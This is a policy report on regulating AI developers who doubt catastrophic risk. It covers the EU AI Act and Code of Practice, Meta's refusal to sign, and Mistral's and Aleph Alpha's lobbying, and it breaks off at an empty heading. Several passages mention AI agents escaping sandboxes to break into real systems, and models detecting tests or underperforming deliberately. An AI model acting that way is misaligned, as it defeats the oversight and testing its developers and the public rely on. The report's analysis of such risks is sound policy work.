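# Using regulation to impose alignment practices on AI developers who doubt the risk

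## What it means to compel safety work from developers who doubt the danger

Companies that build advanced AI already do safety work that no law requires. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and monitor how people use them afterwards. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most advanced models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. As of February 2026, most of this risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

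Voluntary safety work lasts only as long as someone in charge thinks it is worth the money. The leaders of several AI developers doubt the gravest danger it addresses, that people could lose control of an AI system with catastrophic results. A legislature can order their firms to do the work anyway, but it is much less clear that they will do it well.

### Alignment practices and loss of control

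Alignment practices are meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and to detect when it does not. During training, developers reward the behaviour they want. In testing, staff put the model in situations where it could cheat or exceed its instructions, and see what it does. Once the model is in use, monitoring software can flag suspicious actions, and the developer can limit who may use the model and which tools it may use. These practices matter more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

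Loss of control means an AI system acting against human intent in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, separate from harm that people deliberately cause with AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which should have stayed inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows on a small scale how loss of control might begin. The industry is divided over the risk of a catastrophe of the same kind, in which nobody manages to shut down a far more capable system.

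Good alignment work is expensive, partly because it has no obvious end. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A developer who wants to know how a model will behave therefore has to keep devising new ways to test it. That takes researchers, computing power and time, and sometimes the developer has to give up a product. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it fell short of the company's safety standards.

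A firm that puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will see almost no return on spending to prevent one. Even a worried firm has reason to spend too little, because most of the damage would fall on other people. The doubtful firm will still pay for the safety work its customers want. A bank, for example, will pay a supplier to keep an agent from moving money unpredictably. The bank has much less reason to pay for a long search for aims that a model might be hiding from its developers.

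In this report, a risk-skeptical developer is a firm whose leaders reject or give little weight to the claim that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Conviction is a firm's belief that a safety practice is worth doing even without a legal penalty for skipping it. Substantive compliance means doing the safety work a rule is meant to bring about. Formal compliance means doing what a regulator can see, such as publishing documents and filing reports, without doing that safety work.

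A developer who doubts the danger may still run a tighter sandbox than one who believes in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is among those who warn of catastrophe, yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged AI companies to slow down, yet Constantin recounts three cases, which Anthropic described in July 2026, in which its Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into organisations' real systems.

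### Who the skeptics are

Yann LeCun is the most eminent of them. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving for his own company, AMI Labs, to build what he calls world models. He regards large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In an interview published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the Hugging Face agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

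LeCun gave fuller reasons in Seoul on 12 October, when he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean outlet iNews24 (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that no superhuman system will appear all at once because AI improves gradually in many separate fields. He thinks current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software, but those fields make up much of AI research. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This is an odd comparison for an opponent of regulation, since aviation safety depends heavily on compulsory certification. But LeCun was arguing against calls to slow AI development, which is compatible with accepting safety standards.

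These are one man's views, and he voiced them after leaving Meta. Meta's public statements have been milder. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, warned against letting "speculative, sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" crowd out nearer problems. Someone who thought catastrophe possible but distant could give the same warning, because it is about priorities.

Arthur Mensch runs Mistral, a French developer widely considered Europe's top maker of AI models, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026). The French government holds an indirect stake in the company. Mensch directs most of his criticism at his competitors. In June 2026 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of what franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) calls "fear marketing", and said they wanted regulation to stop others from catching up. In September he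 told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for some rivals' negligence. In October he played down apocalyptic risks while promising that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

Mensch accepts that agents can cause problems. In the September interview he said that agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect", that companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral supplies its customers with systems to monitor theirs. He plays down the risk that such problems could lead to catastrophe. Even if he is entirely right about his rivals' motives, the danger could still be real.

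Aidan Gomez heads Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells AI to businesses and governments, and co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. In June 2023 he called debate about extinction through a superintelligent AI "an absurd use of our time" and thought such a takeover exceptionally unlikely (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*). In the same interview he saw "real room for regulation", citing bot farms on social media and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight. That September, after Cohere had joined voluntary commitments at the White House, he told Axios (2023) that he welcomed governments' early thinking about rules.

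By 2026 Gomez had somewhat changed his view of what AI can do. Asked in Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) whether artificial general intelligence had arrived, he answered "in many respects, yes". His main worry there was that democracies depend on a handful of American suppliers. His view of catastrophic risk has changed less. In September he again challenged doomsday predictions at a Canadian AI conference, according to Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026). Yet in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, a Cohere essay dated 13 September, he wrote that he does not downplay the risks and that "AI needs guardrails". He pointed to cyberattack, which he says is getting cheaper faster than defence is improving.

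His company is growing, mostly by expanding in Europe. In April 2026 it agreed to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined firm at around $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Potter (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* that the two companies signed a merger agreement in September, subject to regulators' approval. Gomez says Cohere is not trying to compete at the very frontier. Mensch is trying to, and he told CNBC that the American lead is "not extremely large".

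Uljan Sharka, the founder of the European developer Domyn, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Yet Domyn, Cohere and Meta all appear among the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*, which has a chapter on loss of control. Reviewing a report doesn't mean endorsing it, but it is more engagement than the interviews suggest.

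### Four grounds for resisting a rule

A firm may fight a safety rule because its leaders do not believe in the danger. LeCun objects on this ground, as Gomez did in 2023. A firm that takes the danger seriously can still object on any of three other grounds.

One kind of doubt is about whether the remedy would work. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most advanced systems, and Gomez objected, among other things, that the pause was "not plausibly implementable". His 2026 essay makes a similar argument at greater length, using an example from finance. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules. It gave three rating firms official status and never published criteria for other firms to earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they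 went on to give subprime mortgage securities the top grade. Gomez fears that official AI evaluators, chosen by the big laboratories, would fail in the same way. This history is a good reason to worry about who picks and pays the evaluators, but it doesn't show that evaluation is useless, and Gomez himself asks for standards based on evidence.

Other objections are legal or commercial. A firm may think that a rule is vague, goes beyond the statute behind it, or costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Gomez's complaint that the largest laboratories are forming a cartel and Mensch's complaint about monopolies are both of this kind. Such objections can be sincere, self-serving or both.

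The last ground is fear of losing to rivals. Mensch warned in October that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Developers can have this fear without doubting the danger. A chief executive who is deeply worried about loss of control may still refuse to slow down alone, believing that a less careful competitor would take the lead.

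Each ground for objecting calls for a different answer. A rule that binds every competitor removes much of the fear of losing out to rivals, at least within the regulator's reach, but it does not address disbelief in the risk. Letting firms choose their own method helps those that doubt one particular remedy, but firms that think the whole danger is imaginary then have a reason to choose the cheapest method. Better drafting can meet a legal objection. A firm that does not believe in the risk will change its conduct only in response to evidence or penalties, and penalties will not change its beliefs.

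A firm's stated reason for objecting is weak evidence of its real reason. Its lawyers will know that "this clause exceeds the statute" sounds more respectable than "we think this is nonsense". Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code for AI developers in 2025, for example, did not by itself show what the company's leaders thought about loss of control.

### How much each kind of rule leaves to the firm

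A legislature that wants developers to keep agents from breaking out of their test environments could write the rule in at least four ways.

A prescriptive rule specifies the step a firm must take, such as keeping any machine that runs tests on agents off a live internet connection. The firm has almost nothing to decide and an inspector can check the cables, so what the firm believes about the risk hardly matters. But the regulator has to know the right step in advance, and in AI the right step may change within months.

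A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. It might require that an agent leave its sandbox no more than once in a thousand attempts by outside experts to make it do so. This approach suits a firm that doubts the regulator's preferred method, but it works only if test results predict how the model behaves in real use. If models can tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, a model can pass and still misbehave later. A firm that doubts the danger has little reason to do more than pass the test.

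A management-based rule requires a firm to write its own plan for managing a risk and then follow it. The firm decides which dangers to take seriously, how to measure them, and how bad a result must be before it holds back a release. A regulator can check that the plan exists and that the firm follows it, but will find it harder to judge from outside whether the plan is any good.

A disclosure rule requires a developer only to tell the public or the regulator what it does, or what has gone wrong. A developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it does very little safety work. Any pressure to do more must come from people who read the report, such as customers, investors, journalists and the developer's own staff.

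Existing law on advanced AI relies heavily on risk management and disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", have extra duties to assess and reduce risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one accepted way to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

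Legislators have a decent reason to let firms write their own plans. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. Firm-written plans let a government act early without fixing the details. But they also leave the decisive judgments to the firms, including those that think there is little to manage.

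### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate what such a firm would do if it cared only about money. Full safety work costs it €50 million. Paper compliance, meaning well-written documents but little safety work, costs €2 million. The fine for a violation is €1 billion. The regulator catches outright refusal half the time, since a missing document is easy to notice, and catches paper compliance 2% of the time.

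| The firm's choice | Cost of the work | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | €0 | 50% | €500 million | €500 million |
| Comply on paper | €2 million | 2% | €20 million | €22 million |
| Do the real work | €50 million | 0% | €0 | €50 million |

The firm chooses to spend €2 million on documents. Without the law it would have spent nothing, so the law has had an effect, but the only result is the documents.

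Let *p* be the chance of catching paper compliance, and let *v* be what the real work is worth to the firm for its own reasons, in millions of euros. Paper is the cheaper choice as long as

2 + 1,000*p* < 50 − *v*.

If the work is worth nothing to the firm (*v* = 0), its choice flips once the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 4.8%. If *p* stays at 2%, the choice flips once the firm values the work at more than €28 million (*v* > 28). A firm that values the work at €10 million switches when *p* passes 3.8%. In this model, the less a firm believes in the work, the higher the chance of detection must be to change its choice.

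A larger fine would also lead firms to do real safety work, but with detection stuck at 2%, it would have to exceed €2.4 billion. Cheaper safety work would have the same effect. If shared tools or publicly funded tests brought its cost below €22 million, even a firm that doubts the risk would do it. Catching more outright refusals would not help, because refusal already costs a firm far more than either real work or paper compliance, and it would still cost more than paper compliance if the regulator caught only 3% of refusals. Counting how many firms have filed their documents shows only that they have not refused, which the fine already ensures.

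### What the example omits

The invented firm cares only about the fine and the cost of the work. Real firms also care about their reputation, which can add to *v*. Cohere, for example, sells to banks and defence ministries, and would lose customers after a public failure. But real safety work helps a firm's reputation more than paperwork does only if outsiders can tell the two apart, or if something goes visibly wrong.

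Staff can also put pressure on developers. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". A company that depends on scarce researchers has to take some notice of such protests. The pressure is probably weaker at a risk-skeptical firm, whose employees may share their leaders' doubts. LeCun attributes such fears among laboratory staff to "paranoia", which suggests he would dismiss a similar complaint.

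Liability for accidents is an unreliable way to motivate developers who doubt the danger. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, but the reason is only as strong as the firm thinks the harm is likely. A firm that thinks loss of control is science fiction will expect to pay almost nothing, even if the damages would be enormous. A fine for complying only on paper does not depend on that estimate, because the firm can owe it before any accident happens.

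The example also assumes that regulators never punish honest work. If they wrongly fined 1% of the firms that did real work, the expected cost of that work would rise from €50 million to €60 million, and the detection rate needed to make real work the better choice would rise from 4.8% to 5.8%. Vague rules make such errors more likely, so a legal complaint about vagueness can have merit whatever the motive behind it.

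Honest disagreement about what works is the hardest thing for rules that compel safety work to accommodate. A firm that shares LeCun's diagnosis might spend the whole €50 million on secure sandboxes and nothing on looking for hidden aims in its models, because it thinks leaky sandboxes are the real danger. Its required document would have a thin chapter on hidden aims, and a regulator might well read that as compliance in form only. Another firm, convinced of the risk, might spend the same sum on tests that its models recognise as tests, which may reveal little, and still file a much more impressive document.

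## Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice in 2025

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, whatever its leaders believe about the danger. In July 2025 the European Commission invited developers to sign its new Code of Practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta, then the leading American advocate of freely downloadable models, publicly refused.

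Meta said it refused to sign the Code for reasons other than doubt about the risks the Code addresses, and several firms whose leaders openly doubt those risks did sign. Meta's refusal therefore doesn't show that its leaders doubted the risks.

### What the Act itself requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets the basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested its model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source developers that publish their model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) under a free licence can skip the technical documentation and the explanations for other companies, unless the model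 has systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the scope of these duties, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

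*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, adds four duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. The article does not mention loss of control or any other specific catastrophe.

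### What the Code adds

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives developers a standard form for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The copyright chapter commits signatories to writing, updating and following a copyright policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the policy must cover how the firm finds and respects notices in which rights-holders opt their work out of data mining.

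The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It is much longer than the other chapters, with 40 pages that set out ten commitments divided into 32 measures.

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. In it, the firm must explain when it will test a model during development, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible for what. It must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy. At least once a year after releasing a model, the firm must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

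The next two commitments concern finding and analysing risks. Signatories must identify risks themselves, but four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control to include any case in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. Even a signatory whose chief executive considers this risk unrealistic must write scenarios for it, test the model for it, and estimate its likelihood and severity. The tests must also guard against a model deliberately underperforming, and independent evaluators must normally run tests as well.

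The fourth commitment is to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the firm defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding protections, then assess the risk again. The firm chooses the tiers and the margin, so a skeptical developer could set both leniently, though it would have to justify them in writing.

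Two further commitments cover safety and security. Safety measures might include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, or opening access in stages. These measures must withstand attempts to get around them, such as retraining the model. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft and include sandboxes to stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. The security commitment no longer applies to a model once its developer publishes the weights.

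Before releasing a model, the firm must send the AI Office a report on it. The report must justify the decision to release the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results themselves. The firm must also assign responsibility for risk at every level of the company, give the people who hold it enough staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

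The ninth commitment deals with serious incidents, for which the Code sets deadlines counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

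The firm then submits a fuller report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. Under the last commitment, the firm keeps detailed documentation for at least ten years after release and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as writing, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports his two reasons: the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers", and it contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Neither reason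 depends on any view about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Kaplan also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses had called for a delay, according to TipRanks.

The Code itself supports a good deal of the complaint about uncertainty. A company that carries out all 32 detailed measures has no guarantee that it has satisfied the law, because the opening page says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Firms that follow European harmonised standards, the technical standards that the Commission requests to support EU laws, will be legally presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover, but the Act attaches no such presumption to a code. Many of the measures are also vague. Signatories must often use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The field changes within months, so lawyers cannot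 say with much confidence what that will mean next year.

Kaplan's objection that the Code goes beyond the AI Act also had some merit. Article 55 requires testing without specifying who does it, whereas the Code normally requires outside evaluators. Signatories must give some of these evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and must not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. Signatories must also tell the AI Office how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, and disclose new designs that materially change the risks. The AI Office has to keep trade secrets confidential, but a company may reasonably prefer not to share them at all.

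The best answer to the objection about uncertainty is that much of it comes from the Act itself. Article 55 requires "state of the art" testing and an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, whether or not a company signs the Code. By refusing to sign, Meta gave up the Code's 40 pages of explanation of these vague terms. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had recommended the Code for much the same reason, calling it "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

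The Code can become the standard even for a firm that has rejected it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code says that non-signatories are expected to explain how their measures meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code's. This weakens the answer the Commission can give to Meta's objection about scope, which is that signing is voluntary and a firm with a cheaper way to satisfy Article 55 may use it. If some of the Code's measures do exceed the Act, Meta may have to argue the point one measure at a time.

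Still, many of the extra duties are flexible. A signatory that searches properly and finds no qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one if it allows for the added uncertainty. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories can also withdraw at any time, so Meta could have signed, tried the measures it disliked and left if they proved unworkable. In its defence of the safety chapter, the Future of Life Institute concedes that drafting it involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but calls it the best framework of its kind. Kaplan's objections are good reasons to want a clearer Code but weaker reasons to prefer no Code at all, since the Act applies either way.

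### What refusal changes in law

A non-signatory has the same duties under the Act as a signatory but must prove its compliance differently. The Commission concentrates on checking that signatories keep to the Code. A non-signatory must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and report its measures for the Commission to assess. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how these firms work. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

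The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, a year later. Models on the EU market before the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, but a later model must comply from the day Meta offers it in the EU.

The invented firm in the worked example produced good paperwork because inspectors rarely saw through it. Such a firm might well do better to sign the Code, which lets signatories set their own thresholds. Refusing would draw more scrutiny from officials and raise the chance of detection. Signing also carries risks, since outside evaluators and random test samples could expose superficial work. Even so, an open refusal like Meta's would be an odd move for a company that only wanted to look compliant.

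### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral, Cohere and Domyn were also listed, despite their leaders' public skepticism about AI safety warnings.

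Signing committed some companies to more than others. A company with no systemic-risk model can sign the safety chapter and have very little to do under it until it builds one. For a small developer, signing may be an easy way to advertise to European customers. Google had much more at stake, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, had called the draft a "step in the wrong direction" in February 2025. That same month, Meta's Kaplan complained of "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", as GZERO Media reported. Of the two companies, only Google signed the final text.

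xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded, signed the safety chapter alone. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Musk has warned of catastrophic AI for years, so the choice at least fits his stated beliefs. It also shows that a developer could accept the safety commitments without the rest. Meta had the same option and did not take it.

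### What Meta did next

Meta already had a safety policy when it refused to sign. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, the company replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control. Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and said it would publish a safety report alongside its models.

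The first such report accompanied Muse Spark, a model Meta released the same month. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable in all three areas when people used the model inside the Meta AI assistant. The later *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a version that coordinates several AI agents on one problem, and judged that this version stayed within the same risk thresholds.

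The report on Muse Spark 1.1, dated 9 July 2026, was more concerning. Meta (2026) found that before it added protections, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in areas other than loss of control, where it rated the model's capabilities "moderate or lower". After adding and testing several layers of protection, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every area and released the model.

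These documents contain much of what the Code would have required in a model report: named risks, thresholds, test results and a reason for going ahead. Meta wrote them without signing the Code, but it also set the thresholds, built the protections and decided they were good enough. Its framework has at least one gap compared with the Code, since it does not count harmful manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Meta says it prepares for other dangers separately, and it would have to satisfy the Commission that this work is adequate for any systemic-risk model it offers in the EU.

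It is unclear how widely Meta has made Muse Spark available in Europe. The Act would cover the model even if Europeans could use it only through one of Meta's apps, because building a model into an app counts as placing it on the market. The heavier duties for models with systemic risk might be harder to apply. Meta claims that its new methods can match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). If such savings keep a strong model under 10²⁵ operations, the Act will not presume systemic risk, and those duties will apply only if the Commission designates the model.

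In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code on AI, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024. PPC Land, a marketing news site, pointed out that a company can reject the Code for general-purpose models and accept this one without contradiction, because the two support different parts of the Act. In September Meta was still not on the list of signatories to the Code for general-purpose models. Companies can sign at any time, so a signature between then and December cannot be ruled out.

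### Why Meta refused

Objections to the copyright chapter cannot fully explain Meta's refusal. Meta may well have disliked that chapter, but a firm that objected only to copyright could have signed part of the code, as xAI did.

Open-weight release is a more plausible motive. In July 2025 anybody could download Meta's main models. A developer cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers, and it cannot easily stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. The Code requires safeguards that hold up against such retraining, and it lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a firm may have to take. It makes some allowances for open models, such as ending the security commitment once the weights are public, but these do not solve the recall problem. In April 2026, however, Meta kept the weights of its newest model, Muse Spark, private, a shift that *Life After Llama*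 describes as a significant loss for developers who had built on its open models. This made the problem of open weights much less pressing for that model, but five months later Meta was still not on the list of signatories. It may have wanted to keep the option of future open releases.

Meta was also fighting European regulation well before the Code. In 2024 it joined Ericsson, Spotify and others in an open letter against "inconsistent regulatory decision making", described in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. That year it also withheld from the EU a version of Llama that handles images, audio and video as well as text, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to TechInformed. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* explains that the underlying dispute was over privacy law and training on users' posts, and that Europeans could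 still use the text-only Llama 3.1. When Meta brought its AI assistant to 41 European countries, it left out some features, according to The Decoder's *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*. None of these disputes concerned catastrophic risk, so Meta would probably have resisted a demanding European code on almost any subject, although its signature on the labelling code shows that it will accept rules close to what it already does.

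The evidence that Meta refused because it doubted the risk is weaker. Yann LeCun, who considers an AI takeover science fiction, was still Meta's chief AI scientist in July 2025, but Kaplan's reasons were legal. Meta's framework at the time set limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the company did not reject catastrophic risk in general. However, the framework left out loss of control, which the Code would have required Meta to assess. The omission is consistent with Meta giving little weight to that danger.

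Nine months later, Meta added loss of control to the risks covered by its safety framework, though it still had not signed the Code. Its leaders may have become more worried as their models grew more capable, which is roughly the explanation Meta gives. They may also have been responding to the law. California had required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in four months. The dates fit both explanations. But if Meta had refused the Code mainly because it did not believe in loss of control, it would have had less reason to stay out once it was assessing that risk. Its long dispute with European regulators, which the new framework did not resolve, better explains why it stayed out.

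## European developers' lobbying against duties on frontier models

Meta rejected the Code of Practice after the AI Act had become law, but two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the duties behind the Code while politicians were still writing them. In 2023 they argued that the Act should exempt foundation models, which are large models on which others can build many products. The Act calls them general-purpose AI models. In 2025 Mistral joined dozens of large European companies in asking for a two-year delay.

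### The campaign of 2023

The European Commission's first draft of the Act regulated particular uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament moved to add duties for companies that develop general-purpose models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels. The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft came to Europe to lobby, but the group thinks lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha was decisive.

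Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared his models to a programming language, which people can use to write both malware and useful software. He told a conference in October 2023 that the people who build applications on a model are therefore responsible for making those applications safe (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). In November he made the same argument about the Act in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. Mensch wrote that governments ban malware without regulating the C language, and that with language models, "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". Aleph Alpha made the same argument in lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained.

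Both firms had remarkable access to their governments. Mistral, which had only 22 employees, met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy just over two months after its founding, and its representatives dined with President Macron. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, including one meeting with the chancellor. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat.

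Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation" and had been willing to see Europe's rules diverge from America's. In 2023 he helped to organise an open letter from 150 European companies which said that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". He had a stake in Mistral by then, though he may have changed his mind in good faith, since the proposal had grown to cover foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues. PYMNTS reported that a French senator, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused him and Mistral of influencing the government's position to weaken the law.

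It is hard to say how much the two companies shaped the governments' position. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI start-up, was struck by how quickly an idea he raised with officials turned into a government announcement. Germany adopted Aleph Alpha's distinction between models and applications. But both governments were already at least partly receptive to the lobbying. They wanted home-grown AI companies, and Aleph Alpha's investors included SAP and Bosch, two of Germany's biggest firms.

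### The joint paper

On 9 November 2023, several countries opposed any regulation of foundation models in a technical committee of national governments. Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he would have put the AI Act's chances at 0% to 10%, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

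Later that month France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU economies, set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI "rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a short public document that would describe a model's abilities and limits. It might also include the model's size, its intended use, studies of bias and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming).

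A new AI governance body could help write guidelines and check that developers applied the model cards. Companies could report one another's violations, and the authority would publish suspected ones. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the codes' transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct this, the EU could design sanctions after another impact assessment.

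The three governments' plan was close to a pure disclosure rule. It had no fine, so it relied on developers believing in alignment work and wanting to avoid embarrassment. In the worked example of the invented firm, removing the fine makes doing nothing the cheapest choice if the firm sees no value in the work.

Voss rejected the plan within days. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Voss wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate*, by the digital-policy group Open Future, called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. That is a little unfair, since the law often requires firms to write their own rules, but the plan's real weakness was that it would not have required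 the firms' rules to be good.

### A threshold of 10²⁵ operations

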